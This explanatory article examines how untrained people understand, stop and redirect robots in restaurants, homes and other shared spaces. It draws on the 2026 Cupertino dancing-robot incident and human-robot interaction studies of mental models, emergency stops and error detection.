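# How non-specialist users understand, stop and redirect robots in shared spaces

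## What does an untrained person have to do to keep control of a robot?

Robots have moved out of fenced factory cells and into restaurants, classrooms, care homes, private homes and streets. The people closest to them there are waiters, teachers, nurses, residents and passers-by, few of whom are trained in robotics. A non-specialist user is anyone who uses, supervises or works beside a robot without such training. Some own the robot, some work with it, and some just happen to be nearby. When the robot does something unwanted, one of them is often the only person close enough to intervene. Human-robot interaction, a field that combines engineering and psychology, studies how well they do so.

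### A dance in Cupertino

In March 2026 news outlets picked up a two-minute video from a hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, owned by the Chinese chain Haidilao. The restaurant kept a remote-controlled humanoid robot to entertain guests. The robot dances, shakes hands and gives high-fives, but does not carry food. According to Ngo (2026), in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao hot pot*, the incident had happened a few weeks earlier.

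KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes a robot that danced too close to some diners and slapped its hands against a table, sending chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee struggled to pull it away. Two more joined in, and the robot kept marching in place while they held it. The staff eventually deactivated it, and it froze in the middle of a move. Ngo adds that all three had to keep ducking to avoid its arms. Nobody was hurt, and an employee put the damage at "a few spilled sauces", a quote that The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos* took from the Mercury News.

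Reports differ on whether the staff were trying to use an app or a remote control. TechSpot describes an employee who held the robot while using her phone, apparently to find the controls in its app. SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts In Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026) also describes repeated attempts to shut the robot off through an app. The Daily Beast describes the staff fumbling with a remote control.

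The employee said somebody accidentally set off a more vigorous routine when they "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space". The company told NBC that the robot's movements were preprogrammed and that it "was not malfunctioning or out of control", a statement relayed in eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*. It said staff had moved the robot nearer to a table at a guest's request, and the limited space affected its performance. Both accounts could be true, and neither involves a broken machine, although KTVU left open the possibility of a software glitch.

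The difference between the accounts matters for preventing a repeat. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) separates technical failures, which start in the robot's hardware or software, from interaction failures, which include human error. It divides human error into slips, such as hitting the wrong button, and mistakes, which are deliberate actions that seemed right but were wrong. The employee described a slip, while the company described something closer to a mistake, though it did not use that word. A confirmation screen might catch a slip but would not prevent a mistake. The paper reviewed 52 studies of people and robot failures, none of which focused on human error.

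The Cupertino robot is not the only one to have caused harm without malfunctioning. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot that kicked the child was working "as intended".

The Cupertino robot appears to have been an X2 from the Chinese maker AgiBot. The American Bazaar attributes this identification to TechCrunch, and nobody has confirmed it. In its 2025 manual for the X2, AgiBot tells users to keep at least one metre clear around the robot, to avoid cramped or crowded places, to train every operator, and never to handle the robot while it is moving. To stop the robot in an emergency, the user presses three buttons together on a game controller or uses the app, which requires a second confirmation. Either way, the joints lose their force and the robot collapses.

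That last detail fits badly with the video, in which the robot froze where it stood. Somebody may have found another command, or the robot may have been a different model. The American Bazaar suggests that the robot may have had a kill switch the staff did not know how to use. This is plausible, since a three-button combination would be hard to work out while dodging a robot.

### Five steps

To keep control of a robot, a person has to predict what it will do, notice that something is wrong, decide to act, act in time, and bring the robot back to a safe and useful state. The closest published parallel is Honig and Oron-Gilad's model of how untrained people handle robot failures. Its stages run from the signs of a failure through attention, understanding and decision to action. They adapted it from a model of how people process warnings, in which a blockage at one stage hampers the later ones.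 Their model starts when the robot shows a symptom, which is after the prediction step, where trouble is easiest to avoid.

People predict what a robot will do from a mental model, their working picture of what it can sense, know and do. On either account of the Cupertino incident, this step went wrong, since somebody started or allowed a dance with a table within reach of the robot's arms. What the staff believed is unknown, but they may have assumed that a robot with a face would see a table and avoid it. That would have been a poor assumption, because the basic X2 has a colour camera but no sensor that measures distance (the more expensive version has several).

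The second step is noticing the problem. The staff seem to have reacted only once the crash had happened, too late to prevent it. A dance is also hard to supervise, because a vigorous routine and a fault can look much the same from across the room; KTVU describes customers laughing and filming. *Helping or watching it happen* points out that when a robot fails, users have to work out what has gone wrong largely from what they can see it doing. Less experienced users may need plainer signs. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a partly autonomous robot relied on obvious cues, such as the robot coming to a halt.

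Deciding to act is a separate step from noticing a problem, because people may reasonably wait. One participant in the same study gave a robot 10 to 20 seconds to free itself from a wall, since it sometimes did. Waiting does little harm when a robot is stuck against a wall, but it is riskier when the robot's arms are swinging over a table of hot broth. Hesitation does not seem to have been the problem in Cupertino, at least after the first blow, since Ngo describes the employees rushing over. No report covers whether anyone had doubts before then.

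No one stopped the robot in time. Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* reports that it carried on for another minute after it hit the table, while three adults could restrain it but not end the routine. The reports do not establish why. The staff may not have known the stop command, they may have known it but left the controller in a drawer, or they may never have practiced stopping the robot. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and a video is not enough to determine which is correct.

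The fifth step went better. According to ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026), the robot was back at work by 19 March, dancing more slowly and giving visitors high-fives. Ngo reports that it now stands near the entrance, where there are presumably fewer things for it to hit. The description of this step includes the word "useful" because a robot that has merely stopped can still be a nuisance or a danger, for example if it is blocking a corridor or holding something.

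### Stopping, pausing and redirecting

An override is any human action that stops, pauses or redirects what a robot is doing. Redirecting means changing what the robot does next without shutting it down. Telling the Cupertino robot to step back from the table or switch to its slower dance would have been redirecting. Grabbing it by the strap on its neck was an attempted override that only partly worked.

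Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses a self-parking car to illustrate the options between doing nothing and switching the system off. If a group of small children walks up while the car is parking itself, the driver can pause it until they have passed. If the car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, she can take the wheel and finish parking by hand, or tell the car to steer further from the tree this one time and let it continue. These three options demand increasing mental effort, in that order. After each one, the automatic system takes over again.

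Herrmann uses "intervention" only for temporary changes of this kind, as distinct from pressing an emergency stop button, which ends the process. The distinction is useful to designers, but a waiter facing a flailing robot needs both kinds of control and has no time to classify them. The term "override" covers both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly lists pausing, redirecting, stopping and reversing AI agents among the things people should be able to do. Of these, reversing is the hardest to carry over from software to a dining room.

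An emergency stop is a control that a person operates to halt hazardous motion at once, and that needs a deliberate reset before the robot can move again. A protective stop is a halt that the robot's own safety system triggers, for example when a sensor detects a person too close. People tend to run the two together, partly because they can end in the same way. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid behind a light curtain, a barrier of beams that registers anything passing through it. Breaking the beams stops the robot, and so does pressing the emergency button. In both cases the robot comes to a balanced standstill and stays there until somebody clears the cause and acknowledges the stop. (Balance is a real concern, since a legged robot can fall when its power goes or, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes, when it freezes in mid-stride.)

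The light curtain works without anyone having to predict, notice or decide anything. The design relies mostly on the curtain and the layout of the workspace for protection, and treats the emergency stop as a supplement. Restaurants do not have light curtains. If the Cupertino robot also lacked a sensor able to detect the table, then the emergency stop, which engineers regard as a backup, was the only protective measure there, and it depended on an employee getting through all the steps by herself.

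### How much the robot does by itself

How hard those steps are depends on the robot's autonomy, which *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* defines as the extent to which a robot can carry out its operations without external control. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* summarises a well-known scale by Sheridan and Verplank with ten levels, ranging from machines that do only what their operator commands, through machines that offer options, to machines that make every decision themselves. The level of autonomy affects the kind of attention a robot needs from the person nearby. A fully remote-controlled robot needs somebody's input during the whole task, so that person is already watching when something goes wrong. A delivery robot takes an order and then needs only occasional supervision, so the waiter can do other work but may not be watching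 when something goes wrong. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* gives the more extreme example of Mars rovers, whose operators send a full day's program at a time. The same machine can operate at several levels. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, users of one kitchen system either command nearly every step or simply choose a food or drink and leave the rest to the robot.

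The Cupertino robot shows why a single label can mislead. Ngo calls it remote-controlled, which is true in that a person chose the dance, but the preprogrammed routine then ran without further input. The robot decided almost nothing for itself, yet an employee who expected it to stop when she stopped pressing buttons would have been wrong. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* argues that a medical robot's autonomy level should come with a statement of who sets the goals, who can override the system and who remains accountable. No report from Cupertino names the person who had that responsibility during the dance, if anyone did.

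### Intervention success and its missing denominator

Whether people are any good at all this is a question about a fraction. Intervention success is the share of occasions needing intervention on which a person intervened in time and with the intended effect:

intervention success = timely and effective interventions ÷ all occasions that needed one

When a robot needs correcting, someone has to notice, decide what to do and act in time, and the action has to work. If people get through each of these four steps on 90% of the occasions that reach it, they succeed on about 66% of occasions overall (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Predicting problems mostly reduces the number of occasions when someone has to step in, as when a waiter keeps the robot away from the tables. A site where people predict problems very well could therefore have a mediocre success rate and very few accidents.

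Hardly anyone records how often a robot needed stopping, which is the denominator of the intervention success rate. Suppose a restaurant's robot needs stopping 20 times in a year. The staff stop it in time on 12 occasions and too late on 3. On the other 5 nobody notices, because the arm passes just behind a diner's head. The success rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, but a log of stops would have only 15 entries and give a rate of 80%. Newspapers would report at most the 3 late stops, and someone relying on those reports would conclude that the staff never succeed. Needless stops should be counted separately because the success rate leaves them out. An employee who stopped the robot every time it moved would score 100%, but the robot would get no work done.

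Even with cameras everywhere, somebody would have to judge which occasions "needed" intervention, and that can be debatable, as with the robot that frees itself from the wall after 15 seconds. Public incident records do not solve the problem. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California*, covers the Cupertino event together with a case in Houston and links to press coverage. According to its summary, the robots "malfunctioned or were improperly operated", which leaves open the cause that the employee and the company were trying to explain. The entry's reasoning then attributes the event to a malfunction, which the company denied. Near misses that no one filmed are unlikely to reach such a list.

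In a laboratory, researchers can know how many times a robot made a mistake because they create the mistakes. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people watched a robot and told it to stop when it made a mistake. The researchers knew when each mistake came and could time the command. But this control made the setting less realistic, because participants only had to watch the robot and had no one to serve. Honig and Oron-Gilad found the same trade-off between control and realism in the 52 studies they reviewed. Only a few examined failures that the researchers had not planned, and only one took place outdoors. About 86% of the experiments involved one person at a time, whereas the Cupertino robot had three people holding it and a roomful watching. Thirty of the studies give no information about participants' experience with robots, so we cannot tell whether those results apply to non-specialists.

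## What do people think a robot can see, know and do, and are they right?

The first step in keeping control of a robot is predicting what it will do, which depends on the person's mental model of it. People without training build that model from whatever is available, such as the robot's face, its voice, a colleague's remark or a few minutes of watching it work. Scholtz and Bahrami, who worked on how to evaluate robots from the bystander's perspective, note that even a bystander has to develop a mental model to share a space with a robot. The diners in Cupertino had to do this, as did any employee who hadn't been shown the controls.

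A person's mental model of a robot can be useful for one purpose and poor for another. Suppose a delivery robot halts in the middle of a restaurant. A waiter may be able to explain the halt (a chair is in the way), predict the robot's next action (it will wait, then try the other aisle) or predict where it will fail (it will not notice the strap of a handbag on the floor). Someone who has watched the robot for a month could be very good at predicting its next move but very bad at predicting its failures, because nobody has left a bag there before. Studies often treat these abilities as one. Some measure none of them, because they record what people expect of a robot without checking whether those expectations are correct.

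### What the body suggests

People form expectations before a robot has done anything. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2024), in *Singing the Body Electric*, used a collection of 165 robots designed for social contact. About 30 people had rated each robot from still pictures on qualities such as how competent it seemed, how well they thought it could perceive and interpret its surroundings, and how well they thought it could interact by touch. The researchers then tried to predict each robot's average ratings from 59 features of its body, such as its height, its waist-to-hip ratio and whether it had a mouth. A general-purpose image model predicted the ratings about as well from the pictures alone, so a designer could get a rough forecast of people's expectations from a drawing.

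A robot's body predicted its ratings for touch better than its ratings for competence or perception. Compared with guessing the average rating every time, the best version of the model cut the squared error by about three quarters for touch, but only by about a third for competence and for perception. One reason is that there was less variation to predict. The error from guessing the average implies that the robots' perception scores typically lay about half a point from the mean on a seven-point scale, against more than a full point for touch. These figures suggest that people credited very different bodies with broadly similar powers of perception, although an average over 30 raters can hide plenty of disagreement among them. That would be a risky assumption for a bystander to make, since robots differ a great deal in their sensors.

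Dennler and his co-authors did not compare the ratings with what the robots could do, but *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of comparison for eyesight. People have a field of view of over 180 degrees. Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, has a camera that covers 54.4 degrees, though its face gives no sign of this. At a distance of one metre, the camera takes in a strip about one metre wide.

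In one study, researchers asked 41 people aged 18 to 30 to finish a toy aeroplane using four parts and tools on a table in front of the robot Pepper. Participants guessed which objects the robot could see, asked it to hand those over, and said they would fetch the others themselves. With no help, they guessed right 66% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and the statistical evidence that they did better than that was inconclusive. About half said they had used robots before, so complete novices might do worse.

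The participants then wore a headset that showed them cues to the limits of the robot's sight. These were deeper eye sockets, blocks beside the robot's eyes, panels running from its eyes to the table, and blocks on the table at the edges of its view.

| Cue | Correct guesses | Mean confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 5.7 |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 5.3 |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 81% | 6.2 |
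| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 5.6 |
| Blocks on the table | 95% | 5.9 |

Accuracy varied widely between cues, but confidence did not differ reliably. People who were wrong about what Pepper could see did not realize it. Some participants mistook the panels for beams lighting up what the robot saw, when the panels marked off what it could not see. Deeper eye sockets are probably the most useful cue for an ordinary workplace, because a manufacturer can build them and nobody has to wear a headset.

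### Voice, origin and role

People also expect robots that talk to be better at handling objects, according to an earlier finding that Dennler and colleagues cite. The two abilities are technically unrelated, so a nurse can't judge a robot's grip from a pleasant conversation with it.

In *Believing in BERT* (2016), 23 people aged 22 to 72 worked with a robot called BERT and chose from a list what they thought it could and couldn't do. About 95% thought it could recognise speech, but only 38% thought they could hold a conversation with it. Two thought it could recognise moods, and three thought it could juggle. The paper describes the answers as "far from accurate".

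People also reason about a robot's knowledge roughly as they would about a stranger's. In *Human Mental Models of Humanoid Robots*, Lee, Lau and colleagues (2005) showed students in Hong Kong a video of a robot talking with an experimenter. Half saw it speak Cantonese and learned that a university in Hong Kong had built it. The other half saw it speak English and learned that it came from a university in New York. All the students then estimated how likely the robot was to be able to identify 14 landmarks.

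Students who thought the robot came from New York estimated a 77% chance that it knew landmarks New Yorkers know, and a 46% chance that it knew the other landmarks. Students who thought it came from Hong Kong distinguished much less between the two groups of landmarks, at 76% and 63%. A second experiment with 48 students gave similar results, which is reassuring because the first had 60 participants but its test statistics fit a sample of about 30.

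Lee and colleagues asked whether people respond to robots by social reflex or from a theory of what the robot is like. Their results fit the second explanation better, because the students adjusted their estimates to the robot's supposed background. But the experiment doesn't quite separate the two explanations, because the robot's language changed along with its origin, and language is itself a social cue. It also didn't test whether the estimates were right, since the robot never had to name a landmark. Inferring knowledge from origin would be sensible for a person who grew up in New York, but it's a poor guide to what a robot knows, because its makers can load it with the landmarks of any city.

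Mistaken beliefs about what a robot knows affect the instructions people give it. Lee and colleagues suggest that someone who assumes a robot knows the area will direct it by local landmarks and give it less information. For example, a porter who sends a robot to "the old X-ray room" may be assuming that it knows the hospital.

Social cues can change how people treat a robot without teaching them what it can do. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which people cooperated more with a robot whose manner suited the task, cheerful for a fun one and serious for a taxing one. Sara Kiesler, who worked on that experiment, had studied mental models of robotic assistants with Jennifer Goetz in 2002. According to *Optimus Primed* (2020), a survey on how people picture robots, Kiesler and Goetz inferred people's models from ratings of traits. Such ratings describe the character people see in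 a robot, but they don't measure whether people can explain its behaviour, predict its next action or say where it will fail.

What people are told about a robot's job changes how they interpret its movements. In one experiment, 120 observers watched a robot behave as either a security guard or a groundskeeper. Some had been told beforehand that it was a security guard, some that it was a groundskeeper, and some nothing about its role. People told the correct role interpreted the robot's motions significantly more accurately than those without a specific role in mind. People told the wrong role interpreted some motions less accurately and were confident in their wrong answers. The effect seemed to depend on how easily the role could explain the movement. A robot that moves slowly along a fence could be patrolling it or inspecting the hedge, so someone could watch it for a long time without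 realising they had the wrong role in mind.

That experiment measured explanation, meaning whether people could tell what the robot was doing, and not whether they could foresee a fault. Even so, it shows that a careless introduction can mislead people. If a manager presents a dancing humanoid as the restaurant's newest waiter, guests may reasonably expect it to serve them and hold out their plates.

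Films seem to shape people's ideas about robots less than one might expect. *Optimus Primed* asked 410 US residents what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works, then had them name robot characters from fiction. Their answers shared a few core ideas but otherwise differed a good deal. Which characters people remembered, and how they felt about them, had little to do with their ideas about real robots. However, sympathy for fictional robots was associated with people's social judgments of a real one in a video, so fiction may still affect whether people warm to a robot. Remembering characters' names is a crude measure of a lifetime's exposure to films, and a survey taken at one time cannot show where an idea came from.

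### What watching teaches

Watching a robot for longer sometimes corrects a mistaken first impression. *Mental Models of a Mobile Shoe Rack*, by Rueben, Klow and colleagues, is the most detailed study of this process. The researchers built a robot with no human features that stored people's shoes during a yoga class, and changed its rules of behaviour every two weeks for six weeks. They held 28 interviews with six participants during that time. The rule changes make the study useful because they resemble an unannounced software update. A person who had worked out the old rules would have had to notice that they no longer held and start again.

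Participants differed in how quickly they revised their mental models of the robot to predict its behavior better. They borrowed ideas from other things they knew, used their imagination, and experimented with the robot. They also believed it could sense things even where it had no visible sensors. Some of those guesses may have been right, since sensors can be hidden, but they suggest that people are still tempted to assume a robot can see when it has no face. Rueben and colleagues meant the study to generate hypotheses, and six people are too few to show how often bystanders understand a robot correctly.

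The participants also had to judge whether the robot ran by itself or somebody was driving it. That judgment matters for control because a passer-by who thinks someone is steering the robot remotely may expect that person to notice her and brake.

More exposure can also increase confidence without producing agreement. In *Human Considerations In The Application Of Cognitive Decision Models For Hri* (2013), people watched a series of video segments of a robot at work, explained what it was doing and predicted what it would do next. They felt they knew more about the robot with each exposure, but their answers still diverged across the scenarios. Because the study asked for both an explanation and a prediction, it is hard to tell which gave people more trouble. The divergence doesn't measure accuracy, but incompatible accounts of the same robot can't all be right.

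Watching a robot probably works best when the robot repeats itself and the viewer finds out what happened. In the Pepper experiment, the researchers deliberately never told participants whether their guesses were correct. Many real encounters give no feedback either. For example, a resident who steps aside for a robot in a corridor never learns whether it would have stopped.

### Predicting the next move

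In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well people could predict a robot's next action. They showed 210 people short clips of Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, at a crosswalk, turning, passing a pedestrian or starting to move. Each person watched ten of the 78 clips and, after each one, chose what the robot would do next from six options: turn left, turn right, go straight ahead, let the pedestrian go first, stop or stay stopped, and other.

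When the robot gave no signal, people identified its intention correctly about 14% of the time. Picking one of the six options at random would give about 17%, so they learned practically nothing from the robot's ordinary movement. They still rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7. When the robot leaned, crouched or gestured with its arm to show its intention, accuracy rose to about 44%, while confidence fell to about 4.2. Accuracy was about 58% with lights, 82% with spoken phrases and 88% with written ones.

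The figures for speech and text are probably somewhat inflated. The robot's sign read "TURNING LEFT" and one of the possible answers was "Turn Left", so the task was partly a reading test. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that online videos may overstate how well such signals work. On a street the sign may face the other way, traffic may drown out the voice, and the pedestrian may not read English. They argue for developing body language further, despite its lower score, because it has none of these problems.

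A signal showing what a robot intends to do helps people keep out of its way, even when its plan is bad. It does not help them judge whether the robot might fail, either because it cannot carry out the plan or because it has not noticed them.

### Predicting success and failure

Many newer robots run on learned policies, which are control programs trained on examples rather than written by hand. Robot foundation models are learned policies meant for a wide range of tasks. They turn camera images and instructions in ordinary language into movements. Owners can ask such a robot for almost anything, including tasks it has never tried, so a lay person has to guess whether it will succeed.

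Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied such guesses using real robots' records. They recruited 112 people online and kept 101. Each person considered 16 kitchen-style tasks, such as moving a carrot from a sink to a plate, from published tests of three learned systems. Participants first saw different combinations of four kinds of information: the robot's predicted success rate, its predicted ways of failing, its past success rate on a similar task, and how it had failed at a similar task. The predictions were accurate because they came from the robot's test results. Participants then watched the robot succeed or fail. The researchers chose each outcome at random, in proportion to the robot's true success rate on that task.

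Only the robot's own success estimate made people's predictions significantly more accurate, and even with it they were right only 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average, so someone who always predicted success would have been right more often. Someone who used the estimates well would have done better still, for example by predicting failure on a task the robot completes one time in five, which would be right 80% of the time.

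Some of the shortfall may come from the scoring. Sheidlower and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed that they were confident of success, and counted "neutral" as a prediction of failure, so someone who was mildly hopeful but unwilling to commit would have been counted as expecting failure. On the other hand, when participants reported the highest level of confidence, the estimated chance of success they were shown averaged only about 76%, which means the robot would fail roughly one time in four.

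The descriptions of failures did not improve the predictions, although most participants found them useful. Knowing that a robot tends to drop things can help a person get ready to catch a vase, as in the researchers' own example, even if it doesn't help them predict whether the robot will drop it. The score measured only whether people foresaw a failure, not what kind, and the kind may be more useful to know for a person standing next to the robot. The team later questioned 14 people beside a working robot arm in a university lobby. One wanted to know whether a failure would "damage anything or anyone", and another was worried about a can of soup landing on a ceramic floor.

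The three learned systems in the online study date from 2024, so their success rates are a poor guide to the robots on sale now. People will probably still find it hard to turn a percentage into a sensible expectation of a robot.

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 326 people to bet either on whether a robot arm would put a plastic water bottle in a bin or on a coin toss. Each lost bet on the robot cost the participant $2 of a $10 payment. Between bets, the participants watched the arm succeed or fail. They did not know that a person was operating the arm remotely, so the study tested how people judge a robot that seems to act by itself. It did not measure how often learned policies fail.

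The researchers combined each bet with the person's confidence in a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). The score fell by an average of 3.4 points when the arm failed to open its gripper and pushed the bottle about, and by about 2.5 when it froze for 15 seconds. It fell by 1.7 when the arm dropped a marker into a mug and by 0.7 when it threw a stapler in the bin. It did not fall when the arm threw away a reusable thermos instead of the plastic bottle, and 42% of the people in that condition judged the task a success even though the bottle was still on the table. After the researchers corrected for multiple tests, the evidence that the types of failure differ was weak, but the ordering is suggestive.

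People marked the robot down for looking clumsy and were lenient when it did the wrong thing smoothly. In a care home, the opposite could make more sense, because people would notice a robot fumbling a cup of pills but might not notice it neatly delivering the wrong cup.

Participants' explanations for what they saw could also mislead them. Some who watched the marker go into the mug thought the robot had disobeyed. Violette and colleagues wonder whether people now assume that machines understand instructions, perhaps because they are used to software that handles language well. Someone who assumes this will look for a motive when the robot has only failed to recognise an object.

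After every participant had seen the robot succeed twice in a row, 95% bet on it with at least moderate confidence, including most of those who had first watched it fail. The bet was reasonable, because two successes in three attempts is better than even odds. But three attempts under identical conditions show very little about whether the robot would succeed with a different bottle, or with somebody's hand in the way.

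People sometimes see a robot's failure coming without being prompted. *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (2023) contains 2,452 recordings of people reacting to 46 videos, many of which show robots failing. When the error was predictable, as when a robot shook back and forth before falling over, reactions began before the fall and built up slowly. Shaking is a very obvious warning, though, and a robot about to pick up the wrong cup doesn't give one like it. Novices may also notice such signs without acting on them in time.

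### Does a more accurate model give better control?

Most advice on making robots understandable assumes that people who understand a robot better will control it better. Research on older technology gives this assumption respectable support. Dennler and colleagues cite a 1984 study by David Kieras and Susan Bovair as showing that people use a complex system more effectively when their mental models of it are accurate. But a device that waits for its operator is easier to manage than a robot that keeps moving while its user thinks.

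Among robot studies, the Pepper experiment comes closest to directly testing whether better mental models lead to better decisions. Participants chose correctly if they asked the robot for an object when it could help and fetched the object themselves when it couldn't. Blocks on the table raised the share of correct choices from 66% to 95%. However, the researchers also used these choices to measure participants' mental models, so the choices can't show both that the models improved and that the improvement led to better decisions. None of the cues, including the blocks, made participants reliably faster.

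In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-Based Decisions Across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019), participants in an online survey decided whether to hand control to a simulated drone. Their overall trust in the drone did not determine the choice on its own, because they also considered what they thought it could do and what they thought it was trying to do. The finding does not show whether participants with more accurate beliefs about the drone made better choices.

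None of these experiments had a person stop or redirect a moving robot. Violette and colleagues leave the timing of human intervention to future work, and note that letting people interrupt the robot might have changed their results. The direct evidence therefore covers only how people choose when to rely on a robot, in a laboratory, with a stationary humanoid and a toy aeroplane. It is plausible that understanding a robot better helps people override it successfully, but this still needs testing. Researchers could give an accurate account of the robot to a randomly chosen half of a group, let the robot fail in front of everyone, and compare how many people in each half intervened in time.

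How accurately people need to understand a robot probably depends on the kind of override. Someone with mistaken beliefs about the robot can press an emergency stop as well as an engineer can, provided he knows where the button is. Redirecting a robot requires a much more accurate understanding. Before telling a robot to back away from a table, a person needs to know whether it can see the chair behind it, and a third of the unaided guesses about Pepper's sight were wrong.

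Overestimating what a robot can see can also be more dangerous than underestimating it. A person who wrongly thinks the robot can't see the screwdriver gets up and fetches it, while a person who wrongly thinks the robot can see her hand may leave her hand in the path of the arm. Wang and colleagues' percentages combine both kinds of error, as accuracy scores usually do. An employee who assumes the robot is blind may therefore be safer than one whose beliefs are more accurate on average but who sometimes overestimates what it can see.

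## Can untrained people spot a failing robot and correct it?

Redirecting a robot is harder than stopping it, both for the person and for the robot, which has to understand the request. In most experiments where untrained people correct a robot, they try to redirect it after a problem such as getting stuck or picking up the wrong drink. Few of these experiments involve a robot that could hurt anyone.

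### Stopping and redirecting

Herrmann, who came up with the self-parking car example, writes that people tend to avoid an emergency stop and let the process continue because stopping can mean a costly interruption and a slow restart. He offers no measurements of this. His claim seems more plausible for a delivery robot that takes ten minutes to restart during the lunch rush than for a robot that is hitting customers.

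People also forget to switch things back on. Herrmann gives the example of a truck's brake assistant, which brakes unnecessarily when cars joining a motorway cut in close ahead. Some drivers turn it off and then drive on without it. He proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it comes back on by itself and signals that it has done so. That suits a brake assistant, because leaving it off is dangerous. But a robot arm that restarted by itself after 30 seconds might hit the employee who was wiping up the sauce. Herrmann counts the emergency stop's awkward restart as a drawback, but it is partly there to protect her.

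Herrmann ranks pausing as the least mentally demanding of the three options in the parking example. He ranks trial-and-error adjustments as more demanding than all three, and changes whose effects appear later or spread to other machines as more demanding still. He derived the ranking from a theory of how people plan and monitor their actions, and acknowledges that he did not test it. If it is right, a waiter in a hurry should be better at pausing a robot than at adjusting a setting to see what happens.

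Redirecting also causes trouble when one person's correction changes a shared machine for everyone else. Herrmann gives the example of an office coffee machine, where someone who wants more water in one cup should get it without changing everybody else's coffee. Likewise, a nurse who tells a delivery robot to keep left because there is a bed in the corridor doesn't want to leave the night shift with a robot that always keeps left.

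Robots may obey a stop more reliably than a change of plan. *VITA-E* (2025) describes a control system that lets a robot listen and speak while it works. In 30 trials of each, the robot carried out every emergency stop but switched tasks on request only 28 times. In the two failures, the language model did not recognise the new instruction as a command to act, so the robot replied aloud and continued the old task. Two failures in 30 could be chance, but the cause applies widely because a stop can be a fixed signal, whereas a robot has to interpret a new instruction. A waiter who tells a robot to take a dish to a different table might hear it reply and then see it go to the original one.

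*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers of software agents to build shutdown and override controls that work outside the agent's reasoning, and to let people redirect an agent partway through a job without ending the job. Both are sensible but hard to combine in a robot that takes spoken orders, because a spoken redirection has to pass through the same reasoning that may have gone wrong.

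A robot may not halt immediately when someone says "stop." The robot in *Mirror Eyes* first put down whatever it was holding, then came to rest. That is reasonable if it is holding a bottle, but it would surprise someone who expected the arm to freeze.

### Noticing that something is wrong

People who are waiting for a robot to finish a task notice most of its mistakes. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, returning only to restock it. They programmed the robot to make occasional mistakes, such as leaving out the coffee capsule, and it also made unplanned ones. The 49 customers encountered 43 errors and visibly reacted to 42 of them.

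Customers first reacted an average of 18.8 seconds after the error became visible. The standard deviation was almost twice that, so a few very slow reactions probably raised the average. Even a smile or a lean forward counted as a reaction. Customers physically helped the robot in 44% of errors, or about 19 of them. The 98% figure therefore measures only noticing, among people who wanted the drink they had ordered. Stiber and colleagues could not collect biographical information, so some customers may have been engineers.

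Customers who stepped in wrongly caused new errors, partly because the robot could not detect that anyone was helping it. They also mistook some of its deliberate actions for errors. The robot gripped cups tightly to avoid dropping them, and it sometimes took two cups together because the drink would have been too hot to hold in one.

An early mistake often set off others. In one case the robot dropped a capsule on the floor, mimed putting it into the machine, closed the lid and brewed a cup of hot water. Customers reacted again to the consequences of 14 of the 22 errors from which the robot did not recover straight away. Their later reactions were often more explicit. For example, "Oh no" was followed by an explanation of why the machine was not going to brew anything, which was accurate but came too late for the capsule to be put back.

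Groups of customers gave some detail about 96% of the errors they met, but customers on their own did so for only 15%. A robot that relies on spoken complaints would therefore get little information from someone eating alone.

In a laboratory study, people took several seconds to report a robot's errors aloud. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, had 28 people, most with little experience of robots, build a bench with a robot arm and then tell it how to pack boxes. Half of them could correct the robot only by telling it about a mistake. On average, they reported an error after 11.2 seconds during the assembly and 6.7 seconds during the packing. The researchers suggest that attention may explain the difference, because people had their own work to do during the assembly and stood idle during the packing. If so, a waiter who is also serving other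 tables would take even longer to report an error.

For the other half of the participants, the robot also watched their faces and listened for remarks. When it detected a possible reaction, it paused and asked whether things were going to plan. This cut the average delay to 9.0 seconds in the assembly and 4.8 in the packing. Some people noticed a mistake but thought that speaking up was pointless, and a few felt uncomfortable telling the robot it was wrong. One participant said they hadn't planned to report a mistake because it wasn't clear that the robot could fix it.

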